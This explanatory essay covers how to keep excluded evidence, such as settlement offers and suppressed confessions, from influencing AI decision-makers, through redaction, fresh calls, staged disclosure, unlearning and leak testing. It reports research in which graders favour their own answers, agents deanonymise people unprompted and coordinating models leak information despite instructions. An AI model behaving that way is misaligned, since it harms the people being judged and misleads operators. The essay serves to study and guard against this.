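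A dedicated redactor can do much better. Since 2025, California has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision based on a police report with names, race and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood built a redaction system, bc2, for this purpose and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It uses GPT-4.1 to redact each report and retries if the output changes too much of the text outside the expected cuts.

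The researchers had a more capable model, GPT-5.5, look for missed items in 1,067 redacted reports, and used a sample of human labels to correct for its mistakes. Before redaction, 98.2% of the reports contained at least one item that the law requires prosecutors to remove, compared with 3.3% afterward. This measure is strict, since one missed name in a 10,000-word report counts as a failure, and some of the items GPT-5.5 flagged were borderline.

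An earlier version of bc2 missed something in 30.0% of reports, compared with 6.7% for the current version. These figures also count missed places, which bc2 is meant to remove too. The earlier version overlooked police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, and foreign-language text that revealed ethnicity. Walia and colleagues found these mistakes in the same reports they used for the final score, so the system may do somewhat worse on new ones. For the roofing dispute, an operator therefore needs to test the redactor on real files from the same kind of case, because nobody is likely to think of every abbreviation in advance.

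Even if every listed item is removed, the excluded fact may still be easy to guess. Walia and colleagues had another model score each report for clues to the arrested person's race, then trained a statistical model on those scores to predict whether the person was white. Given two reports from the same county, one about a white person and one about a non-white person, they tested how often the statistical model could tell which was which. Random guessing would be right half the time.

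| Information available to the statistical model | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 82% |
| Everything except what the law requires prosecutors to remove | 70% |
| Everything except what bc2 removes | 63% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

Removing places and more physical details eliminated 43% of the signal that remained under the legal rule, compared with the basic facts. Some of the rest comes from material that a prosecutor should see, such as a victim's exact words in a recognisable dialect, so the redactor can't remove every clue without removing evidence.

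*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents are good at combining such clues. In the hardest version of a test based on anonymous Netflix film ratings, agents with access to public evidence identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In another test, the agents linked records to individuals even when nobody had asked them to. If the deciding call has web access, the model might therefore look up the hotel and find a news report of the offer. The operator can switch off web access, but the model may still recognise a case from its training.

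### When redaction removes too much

A cautious redactor could remove the whole June email. The offer would then have no effect on the decision, but neither would the hotel's complaint about the leak, which the hotel was entitled to present as evidence.

Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured both kinds of failure in *RedacBench*. They collected 514 texts, mostly company and government emails, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. Each redactor received a text and a policy on what to keep confidential, such as negotiation terms. An evaluating model then checked which facts a reader could still infer.

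Cutting out individual words and phrases preserved most of the permitted facts but missed most of the forbidden ones. When GPT-4.1 used this method, it removed 36% of the forbidden facts and kept 82% of the permitted ones. When it rewrote the whole text, it removed 68% of the forbidden facts but kept only 55% of the permitted ones. GPT-5-mini, which rewrote each text twice, removed the most forbidden facts (81%) but kept only 38% of the permitted ones.

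These are 2025 models, and some of the policies were very broad, covering "all strategic business, financial, operational, legal, and diplomatic information". Removing one settlement offer should do less damage, but the roofing case has the same difficulty because the excluded fact and the useful evidence are in the same sentence. Jeon and colleagues' method could also be adapted to check for over-redaction. Before redaction, the operator can list the facts each side wants to prove with the affected documents, then confirm afterwards that a reader can still find those facts.

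Rewriting can also add information. In a check of GPT-4.1's rewritten texts, 3.36% of the facts had no support in the originals. Even a rate this low is serious for evidence, which is a good reason to have the redactor select passages instead of writing new ones.

The redactor also needs the whole file at once. GPT-4.1-nano removed 64% of the forbidden facts when it had the complete text, but 55% when it redacted the text piece by piece, because it could not recognise a passage that was revealing only in light of a later one. For example, "March terms" in the roofer's accounts may look like ordinary payment terms until one reads the June email.

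### Visible gaps

A deletion can draw attention to what it hides. In *Gray v. Maryland*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1998, Maryland had tried Bell and Gray together for murder. The jury could use Bell's confession against him but not against Gray. A detective read the confession aloud, saying "deleted" or "deletion" in place of Gray's name and that of a third participant. The prosecutor then asked whether the police had been able to arrest Gray after Bell gave them this information, and the detective said they had.

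The jurors could easily fill in the blank. The U.S. Supreme Court added that an obvious deletion "may well call the jurors' attention specially to the removed name", which might make the confession seem even more important than the original. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Court accepted a confession that referred to "the other person". According to SCOTUSblog, the majority thought this wording differed from an obvious blank and, together with an instruction to the jury, sufficiently protected Samia's rights. Justice Kagan called the majority's explanation "blink-and-you-miss-it".

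Visible blanks also help language models a little in working out what was removed. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 queries in which Claude tried to recover personal details from edited messages. It recovered 1.53% of the details that visible placeholders had replaced, and none of those that realistic false values had replaced. False values may be fine for a customer who wants help with a letter, but an arbitrator can't decide a case on an invented sum of money. A neutral description, like the agreed sentence about the leak, hides the gap without putting a falsehood in the record.

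A decision-maker that can't fill the gap correctly may still guess. Walia and colleagues suggest that prosecutors who work mostly with one disadvantaged group might assume that every unnamed suspect belongs to it, and treat everyone equally badly. Comparing a model's answers on the same record with and without a visible gap would show whether it makes similar guesses.

### Recognising an author without a name

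Model graders tend to rate their own answers more highly than others. Removing the author's name doesn't necessarily stop this, because a model can often recognise its own style.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and give reasons for their choices. Each model then compared its own answers with those of the others, with no names attached. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer 73% of the time, but according to the correct answers, it should have done so only 66% of the time. It was more accurate overall than the smaller of the two Llama 4 models, but less accurate than both when its own answer was wrong and the other was right.

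The researchers disguised the authorship of each grader's own answer by replacing two words with synonyms, which made all the graders better at rejecting their own wrong answers. In a further test, Mistral-Small's accuracy in such cases rose from 27% to 34%, and Kimi-K2's from 29% to 32%. Thirty human annotators compared the original and altered answers and found no difference in quality. Altering an answer also reduced its support much less when a model was grading answers by two other models, so the disguise seems to have worked mainly by making it harder for a model to recognise its own writing.

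Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise by having each grader paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's own style. This made the graders better at identifying their own answer and more likely to prefer it when it was wrong. With no difference in style to guide them, they chose the answer they agreed with.

This second result may not be a failure to hide authorship. A grader that prefers an answer because it judges it correct is working as intended, even when that judgment is wrong, and would presumably prefer the same answer from any other source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that measured self-preference often shrinks after a baseline correction. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

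An operator can avoid much of the problem by using a grader that did not write any of the answers, which Mahbub and Feng also recommend. Operators often don't have this option when a person's writing reveals other facts. For example, a complaint written in imperfect English may reveal that the claimant is an immigrant, and correcting the grammar could change what the complaint means.

### A coordinator that has seen both sides

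If one model manages the whole procedure, it reads the file, sends the disputed letter to one call, and writes the instructions for the next. Everything it writes to the deciding call then comes from a context that contains the letter.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give each of several helpers only the information it needs. In each of 110 scenarios, a model received a list of the helpers' roles, such as programmer and reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. It then had to either assign the pieces to the roles or write the instructions for each role. A response passed only if every role received everything it needed and nothing else.

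The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best, at 62.0%. The models gave a role something it shouldn't have had about 2.2 times per response on average, and GPT-5.5 did so about 0.5 times. Sun and colleagues report these figures as "leakage rates" of 217.9% and 49.1%, which are the number of leaks per 100 responses, not the percentage of responses that contained a leak.

Most of the misplaced information in these scenarios was merely unnecessary, and a model might take more care with a letter that a ruling had expressly excluded. A response could also fail by leaving something out. Still, even the best model failed more than a third of the time at a task like the coordinator's.

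The deciding call can't correct such a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent receiving free text from another agent cannot tell what the sender included on purpose from what it should have removed. If the coordinator writes "decide whether the roofer deserves more than the hotel has been willing to pay", the deciding call will treat this as part of its task. The report also cites a privacy leak rate of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. Restricting messages to a fixed form helps, but a model can still leak confidential information by putting it in a permitted field.

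The safest coordinator is therefore an ordinary program that copies the approved record into a fixed template. It can't paraphrase the letter or choose a suggestive heading, and an auditor can compare its output with the approved record word for word.

### Evidence admitted for one purpose only

Bell's confession was proper evidence against Bell, so the court could not simply remove it from the joint trial. Courts often admit evidence for one purpose but not another, and then have to tell the jury to use it only for the permitted purpose. American courts don't always trust juries to do this. UNC's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains that in *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that such an instruction was not enough when the confession of a defendant who did not testify named his co-defendant. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Court accepted an instruction where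 the confession no longer referred to the co-defendant.

The operator of an AI system can give the confession to one call that decides only Bell's case and withhold it from another that decides only Gray's. This is like holding separate trials, but without bringing the witnesses back. The two calls may reach conflicting conclusions about the same night, as separate juries can. The operator must not have a third call reconcile them, because the first call's output would expose it to Bell's confession.

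A system can also separate the purposes by making the decisions in order. Suppose the hotel and the roofer had agreed that the arbitrator could consider settlement offers when dividing the costs of the arbitration, but not when deciding what the hotel owes. A fresh call can decide the debt without seeing the settlement offer in the March letter, and the software then locks that decision. Another call can then read the letter and divide the costs, but it can't change the debt.

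Neither method works when the permitted and forbidden uses of evidence affect the same conclusion. A court may let jurors use a defendant's old fraud conviction to judge whether he is a truthful witness, but not as a sign that he committed this fraud. An operator could have one call read the conviction and rate his truthfulness, then give only the rating to the call that decides guilt. But the first call might lower the rating because it thinks he is guilty, and the second might take a low rating as a hint that he has a record. Judging whether someone is telling the truth is also hard without considering the other evidence in the case. For this kind of evidence, separate calls can limit how much one use affects the other, but the result still partly depends on a model following an instruction.

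### Staged disclosure in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have faced a similar problem with human experts. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) quotes an official report which found that knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification. The second examiner was in much the same position as a model grader that has access to an earlier score.

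Researchers later gave fingerprint experts pairs of prints that those experts had previously matched, along with context suggesting that the prints did not match. The experts were likely to change their answer to "no match" or "cannot decide", according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. The paper also cites a review that counted 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

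One remedy is to divide the work. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) describes a system in which a case manager knows everything about an investigation and gives each examiner only what the analysis requires. For example, a toxicologist testing a dead patient's blood doesn't need to know that the police suspect a nurse. But a case manager, like a coordinating model, can reveal information through the wording of a request. A case manager who writes "please look carefully for insulin" hints at what the investigators suspect.

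Some information can't be withheld because the examiner needs it. A fingerprint examiner, for example, can't compare two prints without seeing the suspect's. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) therefore proposed linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners see information. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its distinctive features before she sees the suspect's. She can then make only limited changes to her first analysis, and must document them. This is meant to stop her from going back to a smudge and finding features that match the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory moved towards this order partly because such circular reasoning had contributed to the Mayfield error.

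A later version applies to other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it as starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist should examine the body before reading about the circumstances of the death, and *Biased and Biasing* advises detectives to watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness statements.

Staged disclosure keeps later material from influencing the first judgement, but the final judgement can still depend on all of the material. This suits evidence that the decision-maker will eventually be allowed to use, such as an offer that matters only for costs. It would not be enough where a court had excluded a confession, because the person making the final decision would still hear it.

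California's rule for prosecutors has the same limit. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), a prosecutor first decides from the redacted report whether the case should lead to any charge. The same prosecutor then reads the full file, including the suspect's race, and makes the real decision. A prosecutor who took over the case would have to start again from the redacted report. If the second decision differs from the first, the prosecutor has to record and explain the change. Race can still influence the second decision, but the county can compare the two decisions across thousands of cases. The records could show whether prosecutors added charges more often after learning that a suspect was Black, just as Christian and Mazor's records showed that GPT-4.1 overruled its blind copy more often when the verdict went against the user.

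## Excluded facts the model already knows from training or stored memory

The operator in the roofing dispute can keep the March letter out of the deciding call because the letter exists only in the file. Exclusion is harder in a well-known case. Suppose newspapers report that a robbery suspect has confessed, and months later the judge excludes the confession because the police threatened the suspect. If a model's training data included those reports, information about the confession may be available to the model even in a fresh call.

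Courts call this problem pretrial publicity. In *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the trial court had refused to move the trial after a television station broadcast a film of the suspect confessing to the sheriff. Besides moving a trial, judges can question possible jurors about what they have heard, or delay the trial until people have forgotten the coverage. American courts allow jurors who have heard about a case, as long as they can set aside what they heard.

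The operator of an AI system can do something similar by choosing another model, or by checking what a model knows about the case. Delay is more likely to make the problem worse, because a model released a year later has probably trained on more of the coverage. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunals, notes that training data may include a case's judgment, commentary on it and later related judgments. A published ruling that excludes a confession may also describe the confession.

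The problem mainly affects famous cases and public tests, since an ordinary insurance claim is unlikely to be in any model's training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models have memorised test questions on a large scale. That work concerns models that take tests, but a model that grades them may have trained on the same questions and their published answers. It might then reward an answer for matching the published one even when the published one is wrong. Its operator could also overestimate how well it would grade questions outside its training data.

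### Asking the model to set its knowledge aside

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to disregard what it knows. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether models can follow an instruction to behave as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. Some questions asked directly about later facts, such as who is president, and others asked about something that a later event had affected. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened. The table shows how often models gave the answer that fitted the earlier date, averaged over two versions of the instruction.

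| Model | Later event asked about directly | Later event only affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 71% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 14% |

An excluded confession belongs in the right-hand column. Nobody asks the decision-maker whether the accused confessed, only whether he is guilty.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what they could have known before January 2023. All of the models had probably seen the outcomes of 201 of the questions in training, while the other 276 outcomes came too late to be in any model's training data. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the first group. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because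 elections and wars get more coverage. If so, the instruction would probably work worst for the most publicised trials.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions about events after both models' training periods.

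The two studies had different results for reasoning models. These models did much better than other models on questions like the Olympics one, but in the forecasting study they benefited more from outcomes they were supposed to ignore. This may be because the expected year of the Olympics follows from a simple rule, whereas a forecast depends on weighing many things at once. Deciding whether someone is guilty seems closer to forecasting.

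### Disguising the case

Researchers who test models on real judgments often change the names. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to summarise 500 cases with new names for the people and companies, because models had almost certainly seen the original opinions. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced case names and citations with realistic invented ones.

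Removing names makes it harder for a model to use what it knows about a person, but doesn't prevent it. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave models one fact about an unnamed person and had them pick out a second fact about the same person. The wrong options were facts about people of the same sex, in the same field and from roughly the same period. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 98.5% of the time for well-known actors. For little-known actors it was correct 62% of the time, about 17 percentage points less than when the question included the name. A case file contains far more than one fact, so a model may recognise the case more easily.

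Older evidence was more reassuring. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that even the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised Swiss court decisions, although they did well on anonymised Wikipedia pages. Models have improved much since, and the AI agents that Ko and colleagues tested in 2026 were good at combining weak clues. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes RedactBuster, a system that uses the rest of a sentence to work out what kind of information someone has blacked out.

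As with redaction, some of the details that identify a case are also evidence. For example, changing the names would not disguise the assassination of a president, and a decision-maker needs to know how the killing happened.

### Choosing a model trained before the events

A model can't have learned about a confession made after its training ended. Using such a model is the closest equivalent to moving the trial to a town where nobody has heard of the accused, and it doesn't require knowing what the newspapers reported.

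An operator judging which facts a model could already know can rely more safely on its release date than on the "knowledge cutoff" that developers usually publish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, and do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The cutoff may cover only the main training data, and not the human preference data collected afterwards. The release date is a safer limit only if nobody has since added newer information to the instructions the provider sends with each request.

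An older model is usually weaker. The difference may be small if the trial is a few months after the crime. But if the case has been in the news for five years, the operator would need a model trained before the crime, which would make far more mistakes of other kinds. Appeals and retrials have the same problem.

For model graders, the operator can write new test questions instead of finding an old model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* avoids memorised answers this way by having models estimate economic figures before their official release.

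### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove the reports before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filters for hazardous knowledge by training several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, including an unfiltered one trained on 550 billion tokens. No court could order a new model for each trial, and most operators don't train models at all. A developer could instead filter out a whole category, such as news about pending prosecutions, but the filter would have to recognise every report, including passing mentions in articles about other subjects.

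Leaving the reports in the training data with a warning that the confession was false may not be enough. Researchers in 2026 described an effect called negation neglect, in which models trained on statements labelled false can still absorb them as if they were true. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trained models on documents containing invented facts, offers a possible reason. It found that the documents' apparent credibility mattered less than whether they agreed with one another and stated the fact directly. It did not test warnings, but newspapers covering a trial tend to repeat the same claim in similar words, so a single correction would have a lot of repetition to overcome. If the confession was true, the warning would also be dishonest, just as it would be in an instruction to the model.

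### Switching off stored memory and search

Some of what a model seems to know comes from outside its weights. An insurer's assistant may have saved a note about a claimant's earlier claim, or may search the company's documents and the web before it answers. Turning off memory and search stops new information from reaching the model through them and, unlike changing the weights, requires only a settings change. It is also safer than deleting individual records, since Saleh and colleagues found that copies can survive in summaries.

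An operator also can't show that the whole system has forgotten something by testing the model alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on removing information from models and the systems built around them. It concludes that tests of a model don't establish that the information is gone from outside stores, or that it won't return after later updates.

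### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three goals that are all called unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained without the data, approximate unlearning reduces the data's statistical influence, and heuristic unlearning produces a model that won't reveal the information.

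Only exact unlearning would guarantee separation, because the resulting model would decide the case as if it had never seen the confession. A model that merely refuses to mention the confession could still convict because of it. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for attempts to match a model retrained without the data. It also argues that many tests reward a model for not disclosing a fact, even if the fact still influences it.

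Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, developed a method called UNDO that has three steps.

**Unlearn.** The researchers first suppress the unwanted knowledge by adjusting the weights, θ, to make the following sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

The first term is small when the model gives every possible next token the same probability on the unwanted kind of text, and the second is small when the model still predicts other text well.

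**Add noise.** They then make a copy of this suppressed model and damage all of its weights:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is a set of random numbers, α controls how much of the old model to discard, and β controls the size of the noise. If a weight is 0.50, the random number is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger α destroys more of what the model knew, but the last step then requires more computation.

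**Distil.** Finally, they train the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's predictions. The copy regains the abilities that the suppressed model displays, but it has little chance to regain the unwanted knowledge because the suppressed model doesn't display it.

An earlier experiment in the same paper motivated the last two steps. The researchers took a small model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to match the predictions of a model that had never seen Korean. The two became almost indistinguishable on text in both languages. But when the researchers trained both further on Korean, the model that had originally learned Korean improved much faster, so some of its knowledge must have survived in its weights.

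At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. The main experiments used small models, one of them with 100 million weights, and removed either knowledge of Korean or the ability to multiply and divide. Removing one man's confession while keeping everything else the model knows about crime, police and the town where he lived is a different task and may be harder.

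An operator who never retrains the model might not care that someone else could restore the forgotten knowledge. If two models decide every case alike, what their weights contain makes no difference to the accused. But evaluators can compare models only on the questions they try, and most unlearning tests use direct questions about the forgotten fact.

### Whether the information is gone

Much of the research uses a test called TOFU. Researchers teach a model facts about 200 invented authors, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a model that never learned those facts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to a small Llama model, and all four scored above 0.91 out of 1 on this comparison. Under more persistent questioning, the models still revealed some of the information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with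 87.5% before unlearning.

These numbers probably overstate how much the models remembered. Even a partial leak counted, some questions already contained part of the information, and people who checked ten of the automated verdicts agreed with seven. Still, unlearning reduced the measured leaks by less than 15 percentage points, which is very little for models that had passed the usual test.

Simply translating the questions recovered almost nothing in that study, with leaks in 2.95% of answers. But Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that language can matter. A Llama 3 model made to unlearn facts in English passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. The studies used different models and unlearning methods, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. An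 operator whose files include documents in several languages should test in each of those languages.

Unlike the invented authors, who appear only in the test, a real person appears throughout the training data. Maharjan and Liu tried to make models forget Elon Musk, using questions about him that the models had originally answered correctly without being given his name. After three kinds of unlearning, Qwen3-8B still answered 58% to 69% of these questions correctly and named Musk in its reasoning about nine times out of ten. Llama 3 8B answered only 35% to 40% correctly, but its accuracy on questions about related people also fell to between 37% and 52%, so it seems to have forgotten Musk mostly by forgetting a lot of other things.

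A model may also be able to infer an unlearned fact from other facts it retains. Wei, Niu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2025) give the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They tested several unlearning methods on 200 facts per model and had another model try to infer each fact from what remained. When they counted these inferences, the measured effect of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half.

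For a confession, the related facts might be that the man led police to the stolen money and that his lawyer fought to exclude a statement. Removing these too would make the confession harder to infer, but the fact about the money may be admissible. Unlearning can also damage knowledge it wasn't meant to remove. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found substantial losses in neighbouring knowledge that standard tests had missed.

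Feng and colleagues think some of the pessimism about unlearning comes from bad tests. Evaluators often give an unlearned model a little more training to see whether the knowledge returns, but that training can itself teach the model how to answer. When the researchers trained a model that had never seen TOFU on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, it also got better at questions about the others. The invented authors were unrelated, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. Other tests add text to the question that is long enough to contain many of the answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is.

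This objection applies less to the Musk result, where nobody retrained the model and it wrote his name unprompted. Removing knowledge earlier also seems to work better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that further training can quickly undo unlearning, while filtering the training data is more durable. In their own experiment, they filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. An operator who has bought access to a finished model can't filter its training data or suppress knowledge during its training.

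### Checking whether the model recognises a case

Before relying on a model, an operator can check what information it has about the case by giving it the redacted file in many fresh calls and asking each time which case it is. If the model names the accused, the operator should use another model or find out what other information this one has about the case. The check must not share a context with the deciding call, since a question about a confession would suggest that there was one.

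A model may retain facts about a case even if it can't name it. Maharjan and Liu also made models forget little-known people. The models never wrote these people's names in their reasoning, but still matched facts about them correctly 60% to 90% of the time. Some of these answers may have been guesses, because the questions were multiple choice. In another test, the researchers took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name while reasoning. It still got 63% right.

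A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it used excluded facts. In the forecasting study by Li and colleagues, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations mentioned nothing from after the cutoff date, yet these models benefited most from knowing what had happened.

A better check therefore tests for facts instead of names. The operator can choose details that newspapers reported but the redacted file omits, such as what the robber's car looked like, and ask the model to pick each one from several plausible alternatives. Giving the same questions to a model released before the crime shows how many can be guessed from the file. If the newer model does clearly better, it probably knows the case. The excluded confession can be one of the details, but a model that gets only that question wrong may still have learned about the confession.

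Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, applied a similar idea to American case law. Models read an excerpt from a court opinion and chose which of five statements described the ruling in a case it cited. Demir also tried versions with invented names, with the citation removed, and with only the citation, where a model can do well only if it remembers the case. The models knew much of the case law but did not depend on that knowledge for this task.

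Recognising a case therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge affected the decision. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this connection statistically, by asking a model whether it recalls the direction in which an economic figure moved, then checking whether its forecasts have more predictive power where its recall is better. An operator with a large set of old cases could similarly compare how often the model's decisions match the real outcomes in cases it recognises and in cases it doesn't. This method needs many cases, so it can't be applied to a single famous trial.

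## Testing whether the excluded material changed the decision

Running a model on the same cases with and without the excluded material shows whether its decisions changed. Two further versions of each case help explain the change and judge its size.

### Four versions of each case

This example and its numbers are invented. An online service uses a language model to decide whether tenants must pay their landlords for damage to a flat. The two sides try mediation first and agree that nothing they write there may affect the decision. To test what happens when a mediation message ends up in the file, the operator takes 500 past cases and, for each one, writes a message in which the tenant, who is the respondent, admits causing some of the damage.

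| Version | What the file contains besides the admitted record | Decisions against the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | 200 |
| Neutral | A message of the same length about when to meet, with a ruling to disregard it | 203 |
| Excluded | The tenant's admission, with the same ruling | 218 |
| Admitted | The tenant's admission, with a ruling that the model may use it | 350 |

The leak is the difference between the model's decisions on the absent and excluded versions, which correspond to the two sides of the separation equation. The model decided against 18 more tenants when the file contained the excluded admission than when the file omitted it, a net leak of 3.6 percentage points.

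The neutral version helps to locate the cause, because a longer file or the ruling itself might change some decisions whatever the extra text is about. Here the neutral message and its ruling added only three decisions against tenants, so the other 15 seem to come from the admission itself. If the neutral version had produced 216 decisions against tenants, the operator should have looked at the wording of the ruling instead.

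The admitted version shows how much the message affects decisions when the model is free to use it. Admitting the message raised the share of decisions against tenants from 40% to 70%. The leak is 12% of that effect, so the ruling removed the other 88%. Without the admitted version, an operator could conclude that the model was obeying the ruling when the message would not have affected its decision anyway. Sklansky found that some jury experiments lacked this comparison between excluded and admitted versions.

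In these tests, the operator should impose the ruling rather than let the model choose it, to avoid the self-selection that complicated Wistrich and colleagues' comparison. If the operator uses redaction and a fresh call, the excluded version should go through the whole procedure, from the ruling to the final decision, so that the test can also catch the redactor's mistakes.

The operator also needs a realistic mixture of cases, with enough doubtful ones. If the photographs prove beyond doubt that a tenant wrecked the kitchen, no message will change the decision, so a set full of such cases will make any system look good. The operator should run a separate set in which the landlord makes the admission, because separation has to hold for material that helps the tenant too.

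*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used a similar design to test model graders. Each grader compared a summary by a language model with one by an older kind of program, first with no labels and then with true labels, swapped labels or a "placebo", a credible badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, the grader saw the swapped labels before the true ones. The paper defines an unaffected grader with nearly the same equation as the one for separation, but also requires the grader's explanations to stay the same. Both informative labels and placebos substantially affected the graders. A large placebo effect shows an operator that the model reacts to the presence of a label, whatever the label means.

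### Ordinary variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different decisions on different runs. In the invented example, the operator runs the absent version again without changing anything, and 24 of the 500 decisions change, 12 in each direction. An operator who skipped this step might attribute every changed decision to the excluded message.

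Turning off the random choice of words does not make a model's answers fully repeatable. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, sent the same fact-checking questions to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, with the same instructions and the randomness turned off. The two services returned different verdicts in 62 of 279 cases (22%). In 28 cases, the first service returned a verdict for one side and the second returned "conflicting", while the reverse happened in only five.

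If the operator had run the absent version on one service and the excluded version on the other, a difference like this could easily have looked like a leak or hidden a real one. All four versions should therefore run on the same service over the same period, in random order. If one version runs on Monday and another on Friday, the provider may have changed something in between.

When a model answers "yes" or "no" straight away, as Christian and Mazor's models did, the operator can read the probability of each answer directly instead of running the model repeatedly. But many models write out their reasons first, and by then the decision is effectively made. When Xu checked the probability of the verdict word in such answers, it was never below 99.998%, even on questions where another run might well have gone the other way. That probability measures only how likely the model was to finish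 the conclusion it had just argued for. To find out how often it would have argued for a different one, the operator has to run it repeatedly from the start.

### How large the leak might be

To count how many individual decisions changed, the operator has to compare the two decisions in each case, because the totals of 200 and 218 do not show this.

| | Excluded version: against the tenant | Excluded version: for the tenant | Total |
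|---|---|---|---|
| Absent version: against the tenant | 188 | 12 | 200 |
| Absent version: for the tenant | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 218 | 282 | 500 |

Thirty decisions turned against the tenant and 12 turned in the tenant's favour. Those 12 are no more than the operator saw when it repeated the version without the message, so there is no sign that the model overcorrected. About 12 of the 30 would probably have changed on a rerun too, so the message seems to have caused about 18. The operator cannot tell which 18 from one run of each version.

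Another 500 cases would give a slightly different result, so the operator also needs a margin of error. If b decisions turn one way, c turn the other way and there are n cases, the standard error of the net leak is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 30, c = 12 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.0129, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1.1 to 6.1 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, which is fairly good evidence that the excluded admission influenced some of the decisions.

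Using the same cases in both versions makes this estimate much more precise. Wistrich and colleagues had to use different judges for each version. If the operator had used one set of 500 cases for the absent version and a different set for the excluded version, the same totals would have given an interval from about −2.5 to 9.7 points. That interval includes zero, so the operator could not have told whether there was a leak.

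### Setting a tolerance in advance

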